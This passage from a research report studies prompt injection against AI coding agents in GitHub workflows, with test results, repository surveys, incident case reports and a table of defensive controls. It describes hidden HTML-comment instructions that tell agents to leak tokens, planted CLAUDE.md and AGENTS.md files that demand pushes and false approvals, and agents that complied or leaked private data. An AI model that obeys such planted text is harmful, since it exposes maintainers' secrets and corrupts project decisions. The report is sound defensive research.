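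The results apply more directly to projects that use `pull_request_target`, as the Gemini workflow did. *GHAgentCI* (2026), a dataset of agent workflows, suggests that these are a minority. Of the 9,265 workflows examined for safeguards, 327 used that trigger, and about 147 of those (45 per cent) did not restrict who could start them. An author filter would add that restriction, and the experiment gives a reasonable idea of what it would stop.

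### Tests on newer models

The newest models GitInject tested were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later releases include Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Anthropic's 5.5 models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two later studies tested some of these releases, but neither used live GitHub workflows.

Guo and colleagues planted one fixed text in coding projects. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it 67 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 followed it 0.6 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never did. The low rates may not hold against an attacker who adapts. In a separate test with simulated tools, three standard attack texts never worked against GPT-5.4, but text from a model trained to write injections succeeded in a third of cases.

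In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) replayed 43 attacks that people had posted on GitHub, taken from a survey discussed later, against five models with imitation tools. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out the planted instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and faster model, did so in 8 of the 43 cases. It followed 4 of the 8 attempts to forge a verdict but only 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, so distorted judgements were again the harder problem.

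Sonnet 5.5 returned no answer in 16 of the 43 cases and Opus 5.5 in 22. This stopped the attack but also left the issue or pull request unprocessed. An attacker could therefore keep a report from being sorted by causing the model to return no answer.

Nakibly and Babo repeated the test after removing HTML comments, which GitHub hides from human readers but an agent sees in the raw text. No model then followed any of the attacks. This filter is easy to implement, but all 43 attacks were hidden in comments, so the test does not show how models would respond to instructions in plain view.

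The researchers collected only one response per model for each attack, and they wrote typical prompts instead of using the projects' own. Neither study tested an attack in which the harness loads an outsider's instruction file as trusted, so GitInject's main finding still needs a live test on the newer models. Until then, the result for Luna is a warning, because projects have good reason to choose a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue.

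## Surveys of public repositories: exposed workflows and attempted attacks

Tests have covered only a handful of workflows, but two surveys of public GitHub data from 2026 give partial estimates of how many projects run similar ones and how often anyone attacks them. Wang and colleagues looked for workflows that let a stranger's text steer a model or a script, and judged 3.7 per cent of their sample exploitable. Nakibly and Babo searched issues, pull requests and comments for hidden attacks on agents and found about one in 3.3 million items.

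### How the scan follows outside text

Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Each workflow calls at least one packaged AI action. Their analyser, TaintAWI, reads the workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a program.

1. It marks the issue's title and body as tainted, because a stranger can write them.
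2. It follows them into the prompt of the Codex action. Codex is an agent with tools, so this is a direct path.
3. It assumes that a tainted prompt taints everything the model returns, including the final message.
4. It follows the message into the second job, where a script uses it to edit the issue. This is an output path.
5. It looks for a guard that would keep an outsider from starting the agent. The setting `allow-users: "*"` admits everyone, so TaintAWI reports the workflow.

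The assumption in step 3 accounts for most of the results. When the researchers turned it off, TaintAWI found only 103 of their 496 confirmed cases. Four other scanners, which don't trace data past the prompt, each found 78 or fewer. That comparison favours TaintAWI, since all 496 cases came from its own reports, but it shows that a project can pass an ordinary scan and still have an exposed output path.

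A guard can be the action's own list of permitted users, a workflow condition that checks the sender's name or status in the project, a label that only maintainers apply, or a maintainer's approval. All of these restrict who can start the agent, but they do not limit what a hijacked agent could reach. The scan is therefore mainly a survey of missing author filters, and the cases it found range from a wrong label to a command running on the runner.

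### What the scan found

In 881 workflows, outside text could reach an agent's prompt or a script that acts on a model's answer. An effective guard protected 362 of these, and TaintAWI reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed every report by hand, dismissed 23 as false alarms and judged the other 496 exploitable, across 440 repositories. Other people had already reported 153 of these, which were still unfixed, and the remaining 343 were new.

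"Exploitable" is a judgement about the workflow file. A reviewer can establish that a stranger's text reaches the prompt and that no guard blocks it, but not that the model would follow it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a missing secret, a failing run or a project's own policies could prevent an attack. Some of these workflows may not be in use. When deciding whom to warn, the researchers gave priority to 187 of the 343 new cases, in repositories that had GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) or at least one successful run. The other 156 presumably had neither.

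Most of the exploitable workflows do not contain an agent in this report's sense. Only 103 have a direct path, while 419 have an output path and 26 have both. Of the exploitable workflows, 393 use GitHub's `actions/ai-inference`, which sends a prompt to a model and returns text without giving the model any tools.

One of the most common mistakes came from GitHub's own starter template for summarising new issues, which pasted the model's answer straight into a shell command, so a crafted answer could run as part of the command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the answer as a variable. The fix did not change existing copies, because each project that copies a template gets a separate file, and 93 of the 519 reported workflows still used the old version.

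Google's example for sorting issues had a subtler flaw, which Google has since fixed. Its script checked that the labels were valid but accepted whatever issue number the model returned, so text in one issue could change the labels on another. More than 100 workflows had adopted the example or a close variant. The rebuilt labelling workflow avoids this flaw because it takes the issue number from GitHub's event rather than from the model.

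### Actions that check who is calling

Of the 1,033 reusable actions analysed, only 21 let a maintainer restrict who can start them. This figure makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because 301 of the actions do not use a language model, and the 21 include Anthropic's Claude Code Action, by far the most widely used, and OpenAI's Codex action.

Dividing the exploitable cases by the number of workflows that use each action gives a rough idea of how much such a check helps.

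| Action | Built-in check on the caller | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code base action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Gemini CLI action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub AI inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

Some of the difference must come from what people use each action for, since author filters suit some jobs better than others. Maintainers seldom add a check themselves. Of the 362 protected workflows, 335 relied at least partly on a check built into the action, and only 56 had an effective condition in the workflow file. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that action developers should build in the check and enable it by default.

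The number of exposed workflows has probably changed since this scan, which Wang and colleagues described in May. In September, Isbarov and colleagues searched code on GitHub and found about 30,300 workflow files that mention the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mention the Codex action and 1,600 that mention the Gemini CLI action. Those counts are four to seven times those in the table. The difference does not measure growth precisely, because Wang and colleagues excluded forks and duplicates, which the later search may have included.

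Few maintainers responded to the warnings. Of the 187 priority cases, 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a vulnerability, so the researchers withheld the details and asked the maintainers to set one up. They formally reported the other 85. By the time they wrote the paper, they had received 26 responses, and in 24 of those cases the maintainers had accepted the finding or fixed the workflow. This supports the researchers' judgement in the cases where maintainers replied. Those who didn't reply may have disagreed, but they could just as easily have abandoned their projects.

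### Exposure that the scan misses

TaintAWI also misses some exposed workflows. The researchers checked 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and 13 were real.

TaintAWI's analysis starts from the text that GitHub supplies with an event, such as titles, descriptions, comments and branch names. This leaves a larger gap, because TaintAWI does not track an instruction file on an outsider's branch, which was the most effective attack route in the GitInject tests.

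The scan also cannot follow text that an agent fetches while it runs. Wang and colleagues recommend that the workflow pass only the issue number and that the agent retrieve the issue with a restricted command. This is an improvement because the stranger's words are no longer embedded in the maintainers' instructions, but the agent still reads them. A repeat scan would probably no longer flag a project that made this change, even though the project would remain open to prompt injection.

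### Why a maintainer and an agent see different text

GitHub stores issues and pull requests in Markdown, a plain-text format with marks for formatting such as headings and links, and converts them into web pages for people to read. Markdown can contain HTML comments, which stay in the stored text but don't appear on the page. Many projects put comments in their templates to tell contributors what to write without cluttering the finished issue. An agent usually receives the stored text, including the comments.

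A maintainer can read an issue carefully and still miss an instruction that the agent receives. In July 2026, someone opened an issue in Google's Gemini CLI repository that looked like an ordinary report about API keys with special characters. It contained a hidden comment with an instruction for the project's duplicate-finding agent to expose the repository token.

Nakibly and Babo looked for such text in 142.7 million items. About 95 million of these were issues and pull requests, covering all the public ones that GitHub users created from June to September 2026. The rest came from a public archive that goes back to August 2025 and includes comments. They searched for hidden text instead of suspicious phrases because an earlier trial with phrases had mostly found discussions of prompt injection.

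About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. Two language models in succession narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI system, but 60 per cent of those contained only text from the project's own template. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed that 2,281 contained text for AI systems. They classed 43 of these as attacks, meaning the text tried to make someone else's agent act against that person or project.

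The models had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but manual review found that only 32 of those were. The other 11 attacks were among items that the models had put in a different category. A maintainer who relied on the models' labels would have faced about 31 false alarms for each real attack, the same problem with rare events that limits automatic approval.

The count of 43 is a minimum because it excludes instructions in plain view and those in code, commit messages and instruction files. The archive also covers only a small part of GitHub's recent activity, so the survey probably missed many comments. A separate search of the README files of two million popular projects, the introductory pages that maintainers write, found four attacks, all aimed at visitors' agents.

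### What the attackers wanted

| Goal | Attacks | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 19 | Reveal the credentials available to the agent |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | Promote the attacker's projects or add a backdoor |
| Forge a verdict | 8 | Classify an issue as already reviewed |

One account was responsible for 11 of the 16 side jobs. It filed the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, asking any agent that worked on the issue to star all of the account's projects first. Of the 32 attacks from other accounts, 19 tried to steal secrets.

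Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues, which anyone can open and which triage agents often read immediately. More than half addressed a particular agent the project ran, usually one that sorted issues. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. In nine cases the text named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the workflow file. Adaptive attacks are therefore a realistic test for public projects, at least prominent ones.

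The targets included `openai/codex`, the repository behind this report's labelling example. In April, two issues there contained hidden text intended to extract secrets from the project's triage agent, and one was disguised as an update to the agent's labelling instructions. The census records only attempts, so it does not show whether either worked. In the rebuilt version of the workflow, the agent would have had no stored secret to reveal.

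Some of these people may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an injection worked, and the attackers' accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because such services can receive real secrets.

Only one of the attacked projects had deleted an attack by 10 November. On that date, 34 of the 43 attacks were still in place, some in issues that maintainers had closed. One author had edited the text, and eight attacks were gone, seven of them along with the repositories of the account that posted the 11 identical issues. Old text is still a risk if an agent searches past issues for duplicates or reads a backlog every night, because the agent could follow the same instruction on any run.

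### What the replay adds

In the replay described earlier, only GPT-5.6 Luna followed any of the 43 attacks. It followed eight, seven of which were aimed at triage agents.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model took the planted action when the hidden text was present and not when it was removed. This rule excludes ordinary behaviour, such as listing a folder, that might look like obedience. But because the tools were simulated and the model gave only one response per attack, the researchers could judge a multi-step attack only by its first step. All 43 attempts against each of the other four models failed, which by the Wilson formula used earlier is compatible with an average success rate of up to 8.2 per cent for each model.

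Claude Sonnet 5.5 also pointed out the injection in 24 of the 43 cases and Haiku 5.5 in 12, and both often finished the legitimate task as well. If a workflow saved these warnings, maintainers would have a reason to check the stored text of an issue that looked harmless on the rendered page.

Every attack failed once the researchers removed the comments, which suggests that these attackers had not repeated the instruction in the visible text. They could start doing so if more projects removed comments, but a maintainer could then at least see the instruction.

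### The cost of removing hidden comments

Removing every hidden comment would also break things that projects rely on. Two-thirds of the 2,281 findings were messages that projects wrote to coordinate their own agents. In one project, an agent that wants to work on an issue posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. Projects use other hidden text to set the language of an AI reviewer's comments, or to tell contributors' agents to leave a section for a person to fill in. The coordinating messages became about five times as common between June and September, relative to the number of new issues and pull requests.

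The researchers found only one deployed filter, in GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. It removes all HTML comments, which stops the attacks in the census but also hides a project's own messages from that agent.

Those messages are a security problem too, because anyone who can comment can type an identical one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in 10 projects, that recorded that a change was approved or ready to merge, or that a check was skipped. If a program acts on such a marker without checking who posted it, an outsider could forge an approval without manipulating a model. They saw no attack that copied a project's real marker, but they did not check whether the programs that read the markers verify the author. For anything that grants permission, they recommend a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status.

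They also propose filtering hidden text by author, so that an agent sees it only in comments from the project's members and bots. This would have caught most of the attacks, since 29 of the 43 came from accounts with no connection to the project and another came from an account that no longer exists. The other 13, including the 11 identical issues, came from the repository owner's account, so a filter that trusts owners would not have protected a visitor's agent from them.

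The difficult cases are people with a weaker connection to the project. GitHub labels people "contributors" if they have had a change merged, or if they are members of an organisation but keep their membership private. Contributors wrote 299 of the 1,519 coordinating messages (about 20 per cent), and a strict filter would remove all of these. None of the attacks came from a contributor, so admitting them would have done no harm here. But it would be risky as a permanent rule because one merged typo fix is enough to qualify, as it is under GitHub's default rule for approving runs.

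Bots can pass on text written by other people, just as an employee does when pasting a customer's email into a private issue. One of the side jobs was a request for a new game command with a hidden backdoor. It reached the project through a bot that turns players' requests into GitHub issues, so a filter that trusted the bot would have let the player's text through.

### Attacks that need no agent

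Attackers can also exploit workflows that do not use an AI agent. During their manual review, Nakibly and Babo set aside 30 pieces of hidden text that used script injection to target ordinary scripts. That is not far below the 43 attacks on agents, even though the search was not designed to find script injection. In March, Openwall (2026) carried a warning about an active campaign against workflows with permissive triggers and unchecked input.

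Attackers have done damage on a much larger scale with stolen accounts. In November, they used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Zorz (2026) reports in *Check your GitHub repos* that their program for stealing secrets ran in more than 1,800 repositories and took cloud credentials as well as workflow secrets. The census of hidden text found attempts against 32 repositories in about a year, with no evidence on how many succeeded.

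For most projects, a stolen account or an unsafe script is therefore probably a more immediate danger than prompt injection. This affects which controls a maintainer should set up first. Removing hidden comments does nothing against a stolen account, and an author filter may let the thief through because the thief has the owner's status in the project. Keeping secrets out of jobs that don't need them limits the loss in either case.

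## Case reports: what failed and what would have stopped it

The surveys count exposed workflows and attempted attacks but rarely show what happened after planted text reached an agent. Case reports can show which text came in, what access it gave the attacker and which control failed. They can prove that an attack path through a workflow exists and that someone had to repair it, but not how common such paths are, because researchers mostly publish the attacks that worked.

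Many reports come from firms that sell defences. Aikido sells scanners, Noma sells controls for agents, and StepSecurity sells a firewall for runners. These firms have a reason to call a flaw critical or widespread, but readers can often check the technical details against public workflow files and the affected vendors' fixes.

Some of the cases below are demonstrations by security researchers, and others are real attacks or losses. The Cline case ended with an unauthorised release on users' machines.

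### Cline: from a triage agent to an unauthorised release

Cline is a coding agent that developers can install from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives this timeline:

- **21 December 2025.** Cline adds a workflow that uses Anthropic's Claude Code Action to triage new issues. The agent has a shell, and a setting lets any GitHub user start it.
- **1 January 2026.** The security researcher Adnan Khan privately reports that an issue could hijack the agent and lead to Cline's publishing credentials.
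- **9 February.** Khan publishes his findings after 39 days without a repair. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the vulnerable workflows and begins replacing its credentials.
- **17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time.** Someone uses Cline's npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool.
- **17 February, 11:23 a.m.** By this time, Cline has published a corrected version and revoked the token.

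Cline gave the triage job a repository token that could read the code and edit issues but not push changes, and kept the publishing credentials in a separate nightly release workflow. But both workflows ran on the default branch and shared its cache. They also stored their downloaded packages under the same cache name (Willison, 2026). A hijacked triage agent could therefore replace files that the release workflow would later load and run with access to the credentials.

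The attacker's version installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent, on the user's machine. The Cline program was identical to the previous release. Cline calls the addition benign, while the vulnerability database OSV lists the package as containing malicious code. OpenClaw is not malware, but users had not agreed to install it, and the attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline checked every release since December on its four distribution channels and found no other unauthorised version.

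The thief probably got the token through prompt injection, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. The post-mortem explains how an attacker could have reached the token and credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflow, but it doesn't identify the issue or the run that exposed the token. The AI Incident Database lists a report by the security company Socket that calls the cache attack "suspected", and a statement by Khan that he did no overt testing on Cline.

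Several controls would have closed that route. A triage agent doesn't need a shell, and without one it would have been very hard for the agent to alter the cache. An author filter would have kept strangers from starting the agent, but it would also have left their issues unsorted. The simplest control would have been not to restore a cache in the release job. GitHub's June change to cache access would now block this route by default.

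Cline has since removed its triage agents and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, without a shell. It also publishes to npm with short-lived credentials, so there is no permanent token to steal. Short-lived credentials alone would not have prevented the attack, because an attacker who controlled the release job could have requested a valid credential and published during the same run.

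Cline's ordinary incident response also failed on 9 February, when staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. If they had revoked the right token that day, the thief could not have used it eight days later. Cline now requires staff to test the old credential itself.

### PromptPwnd: a short tool list that could still publish a key

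In December 2025, Aikido disclosed a similar weakness in the workflows of several projects, including Google's Gemini CLI. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes an issue-sorting agent whose prompt included each issue's title and body. The workflow job that ran the agent had a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a repository token that could write to issues and pull requests.

Google had restricted the agent to four shell commands, one for printing text and three for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, whereas Cline's agent had an unrestricted shell. The restriction did not protect the secrets, because an agent that can read a key and edit a public issue can publish the key there. The workflow also passed the issue's text through environment variables, which helps against script injection but does not stop a model from following instructions in the text.

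Aikido tested the attack on a private copy with test credentials, so the demonstration exposed no valid Google keys. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. A design like the rebuilt labelling workflow would have prevented the leak, because the agent could not have read the key and its proposal could not have contained it.

Daelman also reports that Codex becomes vulnerable only if maintainers both admit every user and weaken its default limit on administrator rights, while turning off the author filter is enough to expose Claude Code Action. In Aikido's tests of workflows with that filter off, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged repository token, even if Claude fetched the outside text with a tool instead of receiving it in the prompt. Putting only the issue number in the prompt is therefore not enough to protect an agent that holds a powerful token.

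Aikido says the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but that only some workflows have confirmed exploit paths. The figure measures exposure, and Aikido's report does not show that any of the companies lost anything.

### Comment and Control: repairs that left the key in place

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he had developed with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how it worked against three agents that read pull requests, issues or comments. In each case, planted text made the agent leak credentials from its own job through GitHub itself.

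The Copilot agent had more protection than the other two. GitHub filtered its environment, scanned for secrets and restricted its network access, but Guan reports getting past all three controls, according to a copy of his post on ThreatCluster. Someone also had to assign the issue to Copilot before the agent would start, but this gave little protection because the attack was in an HTML comment that the person would not have seen on the page.

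All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its case critical and paid a $100 bounty, Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 but called the problem a known architectural limitation.

Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's fix added warnings to the system prompt and Anthropic's blocked one system command. Google's warnings work only if the model obeys them. Guan argues that both agents still have more tools than they need. He also claims that the attack still works in principle, but he did not test this by attempting a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

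A related flaw in Claude Code Action supports his argument. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that the action removed secrets from the environment of shell commands but did not protect its file-reading tool the same way. A hijacked agent could use that tool to get the model key. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking access to the sensitive system files.

Blocking a command or a file closes one way to reach a key. Holding the key in a proxy outside the agent's container would keep it out of the agent's reach, so the maintainers would not need to find every tool that could read it. The agent could still distort a review, though that was not the aim of Guan's attack.

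### GitLost: a permitted comment with private contents

Noma's GitLost demonstration in July 2026 exposed a private file without stealing a credential. Levi's *GitLost* describes an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows that ran when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue and replied with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. A request planted in a public issue made it copy a private repository's README into its public reply.

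According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Noma used its own repositories, and the file contained only a title and a short description. The demonstration shows that the path works, but no outside organisation lost data.

Several of GitHub's controls worked as designed. According to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, the agent's credential was read-only, and a separate job posted the one comment the workflow allowed. But the configuration restricted only the type of change, so the comment could contain any text. The firewall could not stop the leak either, because the text left through GitHub.

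The remaining barrier was a model's judgement, which Noma got past with a small change in wording. Accounts differ on which model failed. mcp.directory attributes the failure to the job that scans proposed changes, while Expert Insights says the agent refused the first version of the request and followed the second. Levi writes that the model reframed its output instead of refusing, which better fits a failure by the agent.

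#### Product flaw or misconfiguration?

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added the documentation warning that Noma proposed. Callahan (2026) later reported in *GitLost* that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but had not issued a security advisory.

Several developers objected to calling this a vulnerability in GitHub. In comments on Noma's test issue, quoted by mcp.directory, they pointed out that the researchers had created a credential with access to private repositories and given it to the agent. GitHub's documentation already advised against that. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* also states that the agent's GitHub tools can by default read only the current repository and public ones, and need additional authorisation to access other private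 repositories.

mcp.directory replies that a demonstration has to create the condition it tests. What matters, on this view, is how many organisations have given a similar agent one broad credential because it is more convenient than several narrow ones. The site guesses that some have, but it has no count.

The critics are right about the immediate cause, since the agent could not have read the private file with the default access. But the product could also have blocked the comment, because software outside the model can track which repositories an agent has read. GitHub Next describes a rule based on secrecy labels, much like the confidentiality check in FIDES. The rule would stop an agent that has read a private repository from commenting on a public issue, however the attacker worded the request.

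This control would also block a harmless reply if the agent had read anything private first. A workflow that doesn't need other repositories can avoid this problem with GitHub's `allowed-repos: current` setting, which restricts the agent to its own repository. If the agent does need private information, a maintainer could review each comment before the workflow posts it.

The misconfiguration gave the agent access to the data, and a missing check allowed the data to leave. Treating the case only as a user's mistake would mean that every organisation had to rely on setting its permissions correctly, with no second safeguard if it got them wrong.

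### The August 2026 disclosures and the vendors' repairs

At the Black Hat conference in August, the security company Novee presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the workflows used default configurations and that a single untrusted issue could compromise them. The demonstrations included running code on the vendors' runners and obtaining credentials.

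The weaknesses were in what each harness trusted, and the vendors repaired them in different ways.

| Vendor | What the harness failed to enforce | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The boundary between an issue's text and the runner's files and credentials | Several patches to Claude Code during the disclosure process |
| Google | Command restrictions and isolation from credentials | A new trust model for unattended runs |
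| OpenAI | The boundary between stages of a workflow that shared an instruction file | Separate stages, and documentation that treats AGENTS.md as untrusted |

Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and accepted that its fix would break some existing workflows. Google's new trust model seems to match the fix in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 described earlier. Anthropic needed several patches, which suggests that its first changes did not block every attack path.

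In the GitInject tests of instruction files, an outsider submitted the file, but in the OpenAI case, an agent in one stage could write attacker-controlled instructions into AGENTS.md, and an agent in a later stage would load them. Restoring the file from the main branch at the start of the workflow would not help if the first agent could change it again. A workflow with several agents has to restore the file before each stage or give each stage a fresh workspace.

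OpenAI's separation of stages is a stronger fix than a warning because it removes a connection between the agents. However, it protects only OpenAI's repository. Other projects that run several agents in one workspace have to make the same change themselves, whereas an update to Claude Code or Gemini CLI can fix the harness for everyone who installs it.

### hackerbot-claw: two refusals and a contained break-in

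Some controls worked during a campaign in February and March 2026, when a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked workflows in at least seven public repositories (Sharma, 2026, *hackerbot-claw*). The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent. Most of its attacks exploited ordinary scripts, but some tried to inject instructions into the projects' own agents.

One of those agents reviewed pull requests for `ambient-code/platform`. Its workflow used `pull_request_target`, checked out the outsider's branch and had write access to the code. The maintainers had also turned off the author filter. The action logged a security warning about this but let the run continue.

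The attacker's branch replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter a file, push the change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned the maintainers about the file. It also refused a subtler version in a second pull request. The maintainers later disabled the workflow.

The workflow also limited the agent to a few GitHub commands for viewing pull requests, listing issues and posting comments. Sharma argues that this restriction would have stopped the attack if Claude had obeyed the injected instructions. It would have blocked the file change and the push, but not the false approval, because the agent was allowed to post comments. An author filter would have prevented all three by keeping the agent from starting.

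The attacker also opened two issues aimed at a triage agent at the monitoring company Datadog. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report that Claude refused both times, and that a successful injection still could not have reached sensitive secrets, created pull requests or changed the project's code. Because the model refused, the attack did not test those limits.

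The refusals are encouraging, but they come from only four attempts against two workflows. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7 per cent chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6, so they recommend narrow tools and a step without sensitive secrets.

#### Limits that held after code ran

An attack on a different Datadog repository was a better test of restricted permissions. The attacker exploited a script injection flaw in a workflow that had no AI agent, ran code with a token that could write to the repository, and pushed a new branch containing a harmless commit.

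Datadog's organisation-wide rules prevented further damage, even though the attacker had already got past the workflow's first defence. The rules required pull requests for changes to the main branch, restricted changes to release tags, and stopped workflows from creating or approving pull requests. Datadog also found no critical secrets at risk.

Detection was fast but could not prevent the break-in. Datadog's model-based scanner raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious pull request opened, but the attacker's command had already run and failed. A second attempt succeeded 18 minutes later, well before Datadog merged its fix that afternoon.

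The attacker did much more damage to Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner. The attacker exploited another workflow without an agent and stole a personal access token, which can grant far more access than a job's repository token. According to Sharma, the attacker used the token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious file to an extension marketplace.

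The comparison with Datadog is imperfect, because the attacker may have chosen to do less there. Still, the attacker's code ran in both projects' workflows, and the credentials and repository rules determined what it could do. The same limits would apply if a hijacked agent ran the code.

Sharma says every attack in the campaign depended on a call to one outside domain, which StepSecurity's firewall would have blocked. That is a good argument for using a network allowlist against the script attacks, but it does not apply to the injections aimed at agents, which were meant to produce labels, file changes or comments inside GitHub.

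### PixelLeak: a real loss without an injection

An agent can also publish private material without an attacker. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations were on public GitHub pages. The developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots to their changes for review, and the agents had posted the images publicly. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the images included billing records.

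A rule against moving private data to public places could have stopped this leak, as could a person checking the destination before the agents uploaded the images. Separating instructions from outside text would not have prevented it, because the agents were carrying out their users' own requests. The result resembled GitLost's, but this leak involved real organisations and no planted text.

### The cases against the four controls

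In the table, "yes" means the control would probably have stopped the main harm if the project had set it up correctly. The entries are inferences from the reports, not test results, except where the table says a control held or failed.

| Case | Limited secrets and write access | Separation of instructions and data | Confirmation or author filter | Confined runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cline** (real loss) | Not alone; the triage job already lacked publishing credentials | Yes, if the agent could only choose a label | Yes, but strangers' issues would go unsorted | Yes, with no shared cache |
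| **PromptPwnd** (demonstration) | Yes, with keys outside the agent's reach | Yes, if the agent could only choose a label | Yes, with the same cost to triage | No, the key could leave through GitHub |
| **Comment and Control** (demonstration) | Yes, with keys outside the agent's reach | Yes, if the model reading outside text had no tools | An author filter could help; manual assignment did not protect Copilot | Failed for Copilot |
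| **GitLost** (demonstration) | Yes, with access to one repository | Yes, with enforced secrecy labels | Yes, if someone reviewed the comment | No, the workflow permitted the comment |
| **August disclosures** (demonstrations) | Yes for credential theft | Partly, if the harness did not trust files the agent could change | Yes, if the filter excluded the issue's author | Partly, with a fresh workspace for each stage |
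| **ambient-code** (attack refused) | Partly; a false approval was still possible | Partly, with CLAUDE.md from the main branch | Yes, but the author filter was off | No, the attack stayed within GitHub |
| **Datadog's script flaw** (contained break-in) | Held; the attacker could not change the main branch | Not applicable, as no agent was involved | Yes, with a check on who started the workflow | Yes, if a network allowlist blocked the attacker's download |
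| **PixelLeak** (real loss) | Yes, if the agent could not publish to public pages | Only with a rule against private data in public places | Yes, if someone checked the destination | No, if the job could still upload to GitHub |
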